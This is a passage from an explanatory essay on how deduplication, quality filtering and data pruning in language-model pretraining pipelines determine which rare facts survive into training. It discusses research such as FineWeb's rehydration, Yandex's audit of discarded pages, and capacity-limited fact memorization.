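The 5% figure depends on how a developer chooses which page to keep. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for an open model that removes exact copies before it looks for near-copies. If the 19 erroneous pages are identical, the first step leaves only one of them alongside the correction. The pipeline then keeps the most recently crawled page in each cluster of near-copies. This favours the correction if a site has updated its own page, but favours the error if the crawler visited an uncorrected mirror last.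 The pipeline also runs MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus. If it assigns pages to these parts at random, the two versions have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part, and both survive if they don't.

### What FineWeb's global deduplication kept

Penedo and colleagues at first deduplicated FineWeb globally, across all 96 snapshots. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, removing any page that matched text they had already kept. This left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of them did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb, an existing web corpus.

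To find out why, they examined the 2013-48 snapshot, from late 2013. Global deduplication had kept about 10% of it, or 31 billion tokens. They trained one model on this text and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated on its own, leaving 171 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

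When global deduplication removes a page from the 2013 snapshot, a newer copy stays in the corpus, but the page has less weight. A useful page that stayed online for ten years counts once, the same as a page of keywords that appeared in one snapshot and vanished. Rare pages therefore gain relative weight, and that extra weight had gone largely to junk.

Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so that a page could appear once in every snapshot. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They also tried adding four milder kinds of global deduplication, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, and all four made the results worse. They hypothesize that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of duplicates, while shrinking clusters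 of fewer than about 100 can harm performance.

These experiments provide little evidence about rare facts, since the tests covered mainly common sense and school subjects. They also hardly test the value of repetition, because the models trained on only 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 20 trillion. At that rate, a page present in all 96 snapshots would appear in the training data less than twice on average.

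### Restoring copies by cluster size

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extended the work to more than 1,000 languages and tried to get the benefits of both approaches. They deduplicated globally within each language but recorded the size of every cluster of duplicates. After filtering, they put back copies of some pages, a step they call rehydration.

The number of copies restored depended on how often the quality filters removed pages from duplicate clusters of each size. The cluster size with the lowest removal rate got a weight of 10, so each surviving page appears ten times. Sizes with a removal rate above the overall average got a weight of 1, and the rest got weights in between by linear interpolation. For example, if filters removed 50% of pages overall and 30% at the best size, a size with a 40% removal rate would get a weight of 5.5. Restoring copies this way,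 called rehydration, generally improved test scores, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

In French and most of the other languages they checked, the filters removed pages with no copies, and pages with very many copies, more often than average. Pages without copies include original writing, but also machine-generated text and lists of search terms, which are unique because they are close to random. Heavily copied text includes popular articles, but Wang and colleagues inspected repeated passages and found mostly menus, licences, advertisements and other boilerplate. A moderate number of copies is a better sign of quality, perhaps because somebody chose to repost the page or keep it online.

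*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that documents with many copies tend to be better. Randomly sampling documents to make a smaller corpus gave better results than deduplicating the original corpus globally first. But that corpus had already passed through a quality classifier, which had probably removed much of the boilerplate.

Rehydration partly reverses the advantage that global deduplication gives to the tail. A page without copies keeps a weight of 1 if its group's removal rate is above average, so a page from the favoured group counts ten times as much. Both pages have passed the same filters, but the unique page has a low weight because the filters rejected many other unique pages, not because of anything in its own text. Penedo and colleagues checked the weights against models trained on different cluster sizes, and the results agreed, but this supports the weights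 only as averages.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often remove copies first and then decide separately how often a model should see each page. Ettinger and colleagues reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 12.8 billion by removing exact copies, to 9.8 billion with MinHash, and to 9.7 billion by cutting repeated passages. They then added repetition back based on quality classifier scores. In one example, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of the text on a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times. In this pipeline, how often a rare fact is repeated depends on the classifier's score for the page and no longer on how many sites reprinted it. *K2-V2* (2025) likewise reports near-deduplication across 99 snapshots, mainly so that its developers could control repetition.

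Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, warn that removing too many copies can discard useful information about how often documents occur naturally. They count how many snapshots and how many different sites contain each document, and use these counts with quality scores to choose training text. They also keep several near-copies from each cluster, so a good document can be repeated in different versions. This makes a corrected version more likely to survive deduplication. It might also slow forgetting, as paraphrases did in Chang and colleagues' experiment, though near-copies vary much less than paraphrases.

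Some recent pipelines instead remove texts that mean nearly the same thing. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) first removes exact copies, then uses a separate model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops documents whose lists are too similar. Together, the two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly where corpora derived from Common Crawl overlapped. One reason to compare meanings as well as words comes from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), which finds that as models become more capable, differently worded texts with the same meaning produce the same gradients and so act as duplicates in training. But comparing meanings may also merge independent accounts of the same fact. In the example of the corrected page, the two independent pages could then count as one, and the correct version would no longer be in the majority, as it was after MinHash.

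## Quality filters on web text

A quality filter scores each page separately and drops those with low scores, whereas deduplication compares pages with one another. Filters usually discard far more text than deduplication does. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public corpus, contains about 2% of the Common Crawl text it was built from, and deduplication accounts for only part of the reduction. A fact that appears on a single page stays in the corpus only if that page passes every filter.

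### How a filter scores a page

The simplest filters are heuristics, or hand-written rules. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules used to filter the C4 corpus. They drop lines without closing punctuation and pages with fewer than three sentences. Another widely used set, from DeepMind's Gopher model, limits repetition and symbols and requires a few common words such as "the" and "with". These rules can remove a table of correct match results while keeping a fluent hoax.

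Perplexity filters apply the idea behind small-loss selection to whole pages. They score each page by a language model's perplexity on it:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token).

An average loss of 3 per token gives a perplexity of about 20. Some developers use a model trained on Wikipedia and keep the pages with low perplexity. Others train a small model on the corpus itself and drop the pages with perplexity farthest above or below the median, since repetitive junk is easy to predict and so has low perplexity. Because the loss is averaged over the whole page, a single claim barely changes the score. If one surprising name on a 500-token page has a loss 7 points higher than an expected name would have, the page's perplexity rises by only 1.4%.

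Classifier filters learn to tell a trusted reference collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to page x:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)],

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of such a page in the reference collection and on the web. Suppose formal biographies make up 10% of the reference collection and 1% of the web. Their score is 0.91. If posts on a local history forum make up 0.1% of the reference collection and 2% of the web, their score is 0.05. Whether a page is true affects its score only if true and false pages differ in topic or style.

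### Resemblance is not accuracy

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of high-quality text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, other things being equal. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's scores did not correspond to factuality ratings for news sources.

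A different reference collection produces different mistakes. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier using Reddit explanations and question-and-answer data for chatbots as the reference, the same kind used for DCLM-Baseline. The classifier gave 0% to some well-written news text, including an item about donations to a COVID-19 relief fund, and 100% to some gibberish. They suggest that it learned to associate news with the web and questions with the reference. They picked these cases from the extremes, so the cases don't show how often such errors happen.

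Unusual form seems to put a page at more risk than unusual content. Seo and colleagues' own filter measures how common a page's tokens are in the corpus and drops pages far from the median. They inserted invented technical terms into ordinary 512-token passages and checked whether the passages stayed in the middle half of the scores. All of them did with six terms, and 67% did with nine. A Wikipedia article's title appears only about once per 512 tokens, so a page in plain English about an obscure composer should be fairly safe from this filter. But when they added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, nearly all of it fell among the most extreme 10% of pages. When the Chinese text equaled 20% of the corpus, the filter flagged it about as often as random selection would.

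In the same study, Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixed corpus that was about 13% computer code. Compared with training on a random half of the corpus, training on the half that a perplexity filter kept raised the average score on 20 tests from 5.8 to 8.2, but lowered the score on symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and simple algorithms, from 13.2 to 7.9. Their own filter lowered the symbolic score only to 11.1.

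### What classifier filtering selects

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text that a classifier had filtered to varying degrees of strictness, using several reference collections. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a test of school science questions. With most of the collections, however, as filtering became stricter, the models first got better at predicting the reference text and then got worse. Under the strictest filters, some predicted it less well than a model trained on unfiltered text. These results are evidence against the common description of classifier filtering as a way to find more text like the reference, because training on such text should have made the models better at predicting the reference.

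This follows from the formula. A page can score highly by being common in the reference or by being rare on the web, so the filter selects for text unlike ordinary web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference collection into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring part. The filter in effect also filtered the reference, favouring the part least like the web.

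This improved benchmark scores. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used the top 20% of web pages as a new reference, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this reference scored 50.1%, while one trained on the 1% of web pages that a second classifier ranked highest scored 53.8%. They conclude that filters are useful mainly for removing bad text at scale and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset.

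The pages a filter keeps don't substitute for the ones it discards, which matters for rare knowledge. Nait Saada and colleagues also trained models on pages from different score ranges and tested each model on the others' ranges. Training on higher-scoring pages did not generally make models better at predicting lower-scoring ones. A strict classifier filter would drop text such as a careful amateur's account of a village, written in the style of an ordinary web page, and the remaining text might not replace it.

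### Lost voices and lost claims

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose web pages filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' occupations, interests and locations, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from sites about law. When a copy of the GPT-3 filter dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it dropped 33% of pages by home inspectors. When it kept only the top tenth, it kept 38% of pages by news correspondents.

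Nearly all the filters favored pages by individuals over pages by organizations, even on the same topic, partly because organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues found no significant correlation between a country's wealth and its pages' scores. But one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of the affected pages included paragraphs in another language, or names that the detector misclassified as foreign text.

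Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters that developers have used to reduce harmful content. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed from samples of Common Crawl. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A profanity classifier removed 0.89% for women and 0.21% for men. Quality filters removed far more and affected men most. The filter that used pages linked from Reddit as its reference removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. The quality filters also worked badly as safety filters. The one based on Wikipedia removed about 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

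These studies measured the removal of pages and mentions of people, not the loss of true claims. A home inspector's page may explain how a certain kind of old wiring fails, or it may only advertise a service that a hundred other pages advertise. Lucy and colleagues counted pages without checking whether their content appeared elsewhere. Stranisci and Hardmeier identified people through Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database, so nearly everyone they counted has basic facts recorded elsewhere. A filter could also treat every group equally and still delete the only page that records some fact.

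### An audit of useful pages

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) comes closer to measuring lost claims. It is a technical report on an open model from the Russian search company, which wanted to know why its models failed factual questions. A small model with web search did much better on short questions than a larger model without it, so the answers were online. Yandex then took the useful pages among the top five search results for its benchmark questions and looked for them in its training data:

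| What happened to the page | Share |
|---|---|
| Survived selection | 35% |
| Collected, then discarded | 24% |
| Never collected | 41% |

Yandex had collected 59% of the useful pages, meaning those that help to answer real questions. Its filters then discarded 24 percentage points of that 59%, or about two in five of the useful pages collected. The crawler therefore missed more useful pages than the filters discarded. Yandex confirmed in training runs that adding the useful pages improved models' factual scores.

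The audit counts pages, but a fact removed with one page can survive on another. If each page had a 35% chance of surviving, independently of the others, a fact on five useful pages would have a 12% chance of disappearing from the corpus, compared with 65% for a fact on only one page. In practice, pages about the same subject often share a style, so a filter that drops one is more likely to drop the others. Yandex also built its factual tests around subjects that people search for or ask its assistant about. The audit therefore provides little evidence about facts that hardly anyone looks up.

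### A larger classifier and a cascade

To recover discarded pages, Yandex had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained two classifiers on the labels, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate by the usual measures but ranked documents differently, especially those that the larger classifier scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to the training data produced the most consistent gains on benchmarks, and Yandex concluded that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable text.

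Running the larger classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so Yandex built a cascade. Filters that need little compute remove the obviously unsuitable pages, and the large classifier runs only on the last 5% or so. The early stages need high recall, meaning that they must keep nearly all the relevant pages, because later stages can't restore what they drop. If each of three stages keeps 98% of the relevant pages it receives, 94% remain at the end, but if each keeps 80%, only 51% remain. Yandex's cascade keeps about 95% of relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute. The 95% was presumably measured against the language model's labels, so it wouldn't reflect any useful pages that the model mislabeled.

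### Restored pages were not enough

Yandex also tested how best to teach a model the facts on a page. It continued training a model on different versions of encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a test, then compared the test scores with those from training on the original text repeatedly.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 59.5% |
| Questions and answers only | +0.1 points |
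| Rewritten text only | +2.3 |
| Original text and questions | +3.2 |
| Original text and rewritten text | +4.6 |
| All three | +6.9 |

The rewritten versions put the same facts into new settings. In one example, a sentence about the founding of Saint Petersburg becomes a tour guide's speech on a riverboat. The benefit is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that models forget facts more slowly when they are trained on varied wordings of them.

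When Yandex added the recovered web pages to a much larger corpus, factual scores did not improve as expected, and long training runs sometimes did worse than shorter ones. Yandex attributes this to dilution, with each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training text. More passes over the data didn't solve the problem, but rewriting about 30% of the recovered factual pages raised the score on Yandex's harder factual test by about 3 points in a short run. A longer run with all the improvements to the corpus gained about 5 points.

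A filter can make a model lose a fact in two ways, by dropping the page that contains it or by letting in so much other text that the model rarely sees the fact. Rewriting also repeats whatever a page that passes the filter says, so errors on that page get the same extra exposure as facts. Yandex doesn't aim to store everything in the model and expects it to look up rare facts with a search tool.

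### Training on the unfiltered web

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough computing power should filter at all. They made five filtered versions of a random Common Crawl sample of about 670 million tokens.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Common English words required | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
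| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb rules (these three and others) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and a classifier) | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for many passes if that helped, and compared the lowest loss reached on each. The smallest models reached a lower loss on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions after enough training, and it did so sooner with larger models. The most heavily filtered version had only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, so they repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered sample still gave the lowest loss.

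Large models also coped well with deliberately scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words of other web pages and added these pages to the real text. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with up to four times as much scrambled text as real text than with the real text alone. The researchers attribute this to words such as "France" and "Paris" still appearing together when a sentence is scrambled.

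The computing power needed grows quickly with the amount of text. Mohri and colleagues experimented with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and projected that all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat the RefinedWeb version at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. If the model trains on 600 tokens per parameter, one of their assumptions, that much computation implies about 17 trillion parameters. The projection extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

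With less computing power, removing the filter lets the model see facts on pages that would have been discarded, but it sees facts on the other pages less often. If the model trains on a fixed number of tokens, it sees each page that would have passed the RefinedWeb rules only about an eighth as often, because the added pages take up the rest of its training.

### When the unfiltered text is wrong

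Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more damage than junk, because models learn the falsehoods. To estimate how common such statements are, they searched Common Crawl for keywords from multiple-choice questions in four subjects. They then used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
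|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

In these subjects, at least 92% of the pages that took a side supported the correct answer, so it seems uncommon for wrong pages to outnumber correct ones. But these are textbook questions with distinctive keywords, and few people spread myths about them. Even with an average of 0.14 refuting pages, most pages could be wrong on a few questions. Mohri and colleagues describe the study as very brief and acknowledge that models trained on unfiltered text may learn some inaccuracies.

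They also work out when a filter helps, using a simplified model that matches the frequencies in its relevant training text. If P is the share of that text with the correct answer, and the filter keeps a share r of the correct text and w of the wrong text, the filter lowers the loss on the correct answer by

−log[P + (1 − P) × w/r].

The filter helps only if it keeps a larger share of the correct text than of the wrong text. Suppose 20% of the text on a question gives the correct answer. A filter that keeps half of the correct text and a quarter of the wrong text raises that answer's probability from 20% to 33%. If the correct answer appears mostly in informal posts and the wrong one in polished articles, the filter might instead keep 10% of the correct text and 50% of the wrong text, and the probability would fall to 5%. When 95% of the text is already correct, even a perfect filter lowers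 the loss by only 0.05.

### Repeating a small filtered corpus

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares RefinedWeb text with DCLM-Baseline, the 10% of those documents that a classifier ranked highest. At several amounts of training compute, ten passes over the smaller corpus gave better average scores on 22 tests than one pass over the larger one. The result depended on stronger weight decay, which limits how closely a model fits repeated text.

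The two results are compatible. The larger corpus here had already been filtered with the RefinedWeb rules, and models saw it only once, whereas Mohri and colleagues trained on raw text for as long as it helped. The computing budgets also differ, since one set of runs used about 2 × 10²² operations to train models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, far below the projected 10³⁰. According to the paper itself, heavy repetition of the small corpus should work less well than a few passes over the large one when data is much scarcer than computing power.

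In the same runs, training on more distinct pages also gave higher scores. With the best weight decay in each case, one pass over 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline gave a score of 0.550, and ten passes over a tenth as much text gave 0.523. All of this text had passed the same filter, so the difference came from having fewer distinct pages. These scores are averages over all the tests, so they don't show how much of the difference was in factual knowledge.

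### What validation loss can show

Mohri and colleagues mainly measured validation loss, the average loss on text held out from training. Their results are good evidence that the models learned something from the discarded pages. Two of the three validation sets were filtered web text and the third was written by a language model, so the discarded pages helped models predict even the kind of text that filters would keep.

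Validation loss is a much weaker measure of whether a model knows rare facts, because it averages over every token. If the answers to obscure questions make up one in 100,000 validation tokens, and a filter raises the loss on each of those tokens from 2 to 8, the average loss rises by only 0.00006. For comparison, the best loss in the main experiment was 3.37. Filtered validation sets are also unlikely to contain many facts that appear only on discarded pages. And if the validation text repeats a popular mistake, a model that has learned the truth gets a higher loss on that text than one that has learned the mistake.

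The choice of validation text affects how well loss predicts even common abilities. Researchers at Yandex ranked a set of models by their loss on held-out training documents and by their average benchmark score, and the rankings agreed only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to 87–94% when they chose validation sets to match the benchmarks. Mohri and colleagues also checked three benchmarks, and the scores roughly followed the loss, but these benchmarks cover common sense and school science rather than rare knowledge.

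Yandex's runs with the useful pages added come closer to directly testing what filters remove, but the added pages included some that the crawler had never collected, as well as some that the filters had discarded.

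## Pruning the data and pruning the model

A model's capacity limits how much it can store, so a fact that passes every filter can still be missing from the trained model. If the model was never going to store a fact, dropping it from the training data does no harm and may make room for another. By this argument, deleting correct facts from the data can increase the number the model stores.

### How much a model can hold

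Researchers usually express capacity in bits. A fact whose answer is one of 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits to store, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A model that stores each parameter as a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits per parameter, so it can store only a limited number of unrelated facts.

Measured capacities are much lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits per parameter with random sequences. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 110 million parameters holds 27.5 megabytes. That is enough for 22 million ten-bit facts, but the model also has to learn grammar, spelling and everything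 else that helps predict text.

Basareh and colleagues themselves think that capacity may be much larger. They trained one-layer networks on random facts in the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest network that could memorize every fact in a set. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider network could hold many more.

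However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which has a separate list of numbers for every entity and relation and grew with the set of facts. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and no table entry for each minor composer, so it must store that information in its other parameters. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can be surprisingly small, but it doesn't remove the limit on how much all the parameters together can store.

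### Recall depends on frequency and size together

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated system checked whether the references were real, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the following formula explained 60% of the variation in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

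quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The formula gives these scores:

| Model size | Topic with 100 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.57 |
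| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.81 |

By this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. Within a topic, larger models also recall less-cited papers. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The best model in the study, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

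Smith and colleagues had no access to the models' training data and didn't vary frequency independently of other factors. A topic with only 32 works is harder partly because naming ten of them requires knowing nearly a third of the literature.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues did control the frequency in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), by mixing invented biographies into web text and training models from scratch. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 10–25% of its training text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, went from almost zero accuracy at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share. With a 20% share, the smaller model had still learned almost none of the biographies after 16 times as much training, by which point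 it had been trained on each one about 200 times.

Gu and colleagues explain these jumps as a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited capacity minimizes its average loss by storing whatever reduces the loss most per bit. Storing a fact helps only when that fact comes up, so the benefit is proportional to the fact's frequency. A fact is worth storing only if it reduces the loss more than using the same bits for general web text would. Larger models gain less from using extra bits for web text because they have already learned its most useful patterns. The frequency a fact needs therefore falls as models grow, so Chang and colleagues' threshold for repetition can't be a single number for all models.

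Besides lacking space for rare material, a model can fail to retain it because updates from common material overwrite it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted two small artificial tasks, such as comparing pairs of tokens by a hidden order, into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. In a simplified version of the experiment, small networks learned some of a rare task each time it appeared, but updates from common tasks overwrote it before the next appearance. Larger networks retained enough between appearances to build on what they had learned.

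To isolate forgetting, Huang and colleagues kept a task's overall frequency constant and varied the gaps between appearances. Longer gaps led to higher loss on the task. Each task had a rule to learn, so the results may not carry over exactly to isolated facts.

### A model with room for 1,000 of 5,000 facts

Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers, and a model has 10,000 bits of capacity for them. It could store 1,000 facts completely, or it could store 2 bits about each of the 5,000, which would narrow every answer from 1,024 options to 256.

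If all the facts are equally common, both choices give the same average loss. In the first, the model stores a fifth of the facts completely and lacks 10 bits for each of the others, an average of 8 bits per fact. In the second, it lacks 8 bits for every fact. But the model answers at least 20% of questions correctly with the first choice and only 0.4% with the second. Training to minimize the loss doesn't favor the first.

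Spreading memory thinly also makes a model accept falsehoods. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves this for random facts that make up a tiny fraction of all plausible claims. A model that recognizes every true claim and retains b bits per fact must also accept at least a share 2⁻ᵇ of the false ones. With 2 bits per fact, that share is 25%, which matches the 256 of 1,024 options still left. With 10 bits, it is about 0.1%. A stricter threshold for accepting claims can lower this share only by also rejecting some true ones.

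In real text, some facts are much more common than others, which creates a second problem. Suppose the 5,000 facts follow Zipf's law and appear 500,000 times in total in the training text, and a fact must appear 100 times for the model to store it. The most common fact then appears about 55,000 times, the 1,000th most common about 55 times and the least common 11 times. Only the 549 most common facts reach 100 appearances, so the model leaves almost half of its space for facts unused.

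| Training text (500,000 mentions) | Mentions of the 1st fact | Mentions of the 1,000th fact | Facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 facts | 54,978 | 55 | 549 |
| The 1,000 most common facts | 66,796 | 67 | 667 |
| The same 1,000, equally often | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Dropping 4,000 facts helps only a little, because most of the freed mentions go to facts the model was already learning. Making the remaining facts equally common helps much more. Only the 109 most common facts get fewer mentions than in the full corpus, and at 500 each they are still well above the threshold. The gain comes from the 451 facts ranked 550th to 1,000th, which the model had not learned before. The 4,000 dropped facts are gone from the training data, but this model wasn't learning them anyway.

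### Selecting facts by loss

In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) make the strongest case for pruning facts from training data. They show that when the facts in the data contain more information than a model can hold, the model's accuracy on facts falls below what its capacity allows. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear much more often than others. Their remedy, as in the toy example, is to limit the number of facts and flatten their frequencies.

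The selection uses only the training loss, so it doesn't require counting how often each fact appears. According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space without being learnable and puts more emphasis on "rarer but learnable facts".

One rule of this kind for the toy example would first train the model on everything, then keep the 1,000 facts with the lowest loss and discard the rest. The kept facts would mostly be common ones, since a fact with 90 mentions should be closer to being learned than one with 11. The rule would then remove some mentions of the facts with the very lowest loss, because the model has already learned them.

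On partly synthetic data, the method of Ye and colleagues raised accuracy to the capacity limit. They also used it to train a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on a fact-annotated version of Wikipedia. The model memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, and matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full corpus.

The comparison with the larger model reflects the weakness of standard training as much as the benefit of pruning. With the same standard training, the larger model learned only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small one, despite having about twelve times as many parameters. If capacity grows roughly in proportion to size, the larger model must have used its capacity poorly or seen the facts too few times to fill it. With better-chosen data, it could presumably have learned far more.

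Basareh and colleagues' results also suggest that skewed data is harmful because rare facts get too little exposure. In their experiments, memorization scaled about as well when the frequencies of facts followed Zipf's law as when they were equal. But every fact appeared at least once in every training step, for up to 40,000 steps, so even the rarest fact had ample exposure, far more than rare facts get in web text.

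Rare facts therefore gain if they are just below the frequency at which the model would learn them, and drop out if they are far below it. The 1.3-fold increase is a total, so it could hide losses among the rarest facts if standard training had taught the model any of them.

Feldman's earlier argument for memorizing every singleton is consistent with this, because his theory assumes that fitting one more example doesn't make the model fit the others less well. When capacity is limited, storing a fact that appears once can displace one that appears ten times, and the more frequent fact is likely to be more useful.

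The bigger risk comes from reusing the pruned data. Suppose a developer later trains a model with room for all 5,000 toy facts, and does so for ten times as long. On the full corpus, even the last fact appears 110 times during training, so the model learns all 5,000. On the corpus pruned for the small model, it can learn at most 1,000. A pruned dataset suits one model size and one training length, so a developer who wants to reuse it should keep the discarded text.

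The method also selects data without checking whether it is true. A false claim that appears often and without contradiction is easy to learn, so the method would keep it. When a true claim is outnumbered by false versions, its loss stays high however long the model trains. A rule that skips whatever the model fails to learn could therefore drop the true claim, leaving nothing in the data to contradict the false one. An annotated Wikipedia corpus probably contains few such conflicts, so it is a poor test of this risk.

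Gu and colleagues had already found that a cruder method helps, which is to drop biographies at random while keeping their total share of the training text unchanged. Halving the number of biographies therefore doubled the frequency of each remaining one. This can raise the remaining ones above the threshold, and models memorized significantly more biographies, both invented ones and real ones from Wikipedia. The discarded biographies were as accurate as those kept. Their other method, adding compact rewordings of the facts, also raises the frequency of each fact, but without discarding any.

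### Pruning by perplexity

Earlier studies of data pruning instead measured how much text a developer could remove without making a model worse overall. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked passages from a 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl by their perplexity under a separate model. They kept only the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking and trained 124-million-parameter models on it.

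Keeping the passages of middle difficulty worked best. Training on the middle 50% improved perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with using everything, and training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best gain was 1.5%. Keeping the easiest passages was never the best choice.

The 124-million-parameter models all trained on 33 billion tokens, so those using the full sample made about four passes over it, while those using only the middle 30% made more than 14. Marion and colleagues also tried ranking passages by how much of their text a model could reproduce word for word. Of the subsets chosen this way, the least memorized passages generally worked best, but none beat using all the data.

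Marion and colleagues kept the middle of their data, much as Ye and colleagues did, since both methods cut back very easy and very hard material. But Marion and colleagues scored whole passages of 2,048 tokens, so their method removed facts along with the surrounding text, whether or not the model could learn those facts. They measured success by perplexity on similar web text and by six language-understanding tasks, neither of which would reveal a loss of obscure facts.

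Later work suggests that perplexity pruning is more useful in some settings and less useful in others. The Decoder's *MIT's perplexity-based data pruning helps big language models learn faster* describes a method in which small models choose the training data for much larger ones. The larger models then did better on benchmarks after fewer training steps. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared Marion and colleagues' approach with two other training schemes on a 7-billion-parameter model. Both alternatives gave a lower and less variable test loss than keeping the bottom, middle or top third of the data.

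Using a small model to choose data for a large one is especially risky for rare knowledge. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's results on a narrow subject may be a poor guide, or no guide, to a larger model's, because the small model can be below the threshold and the large one above it. A page full of obscure facts may have high perplexity only because the small model lacks the capacity to learn them. Mohri and colleagues found that filters which helped the smallest models eventually held back larger ones.

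### Removing parameters after training

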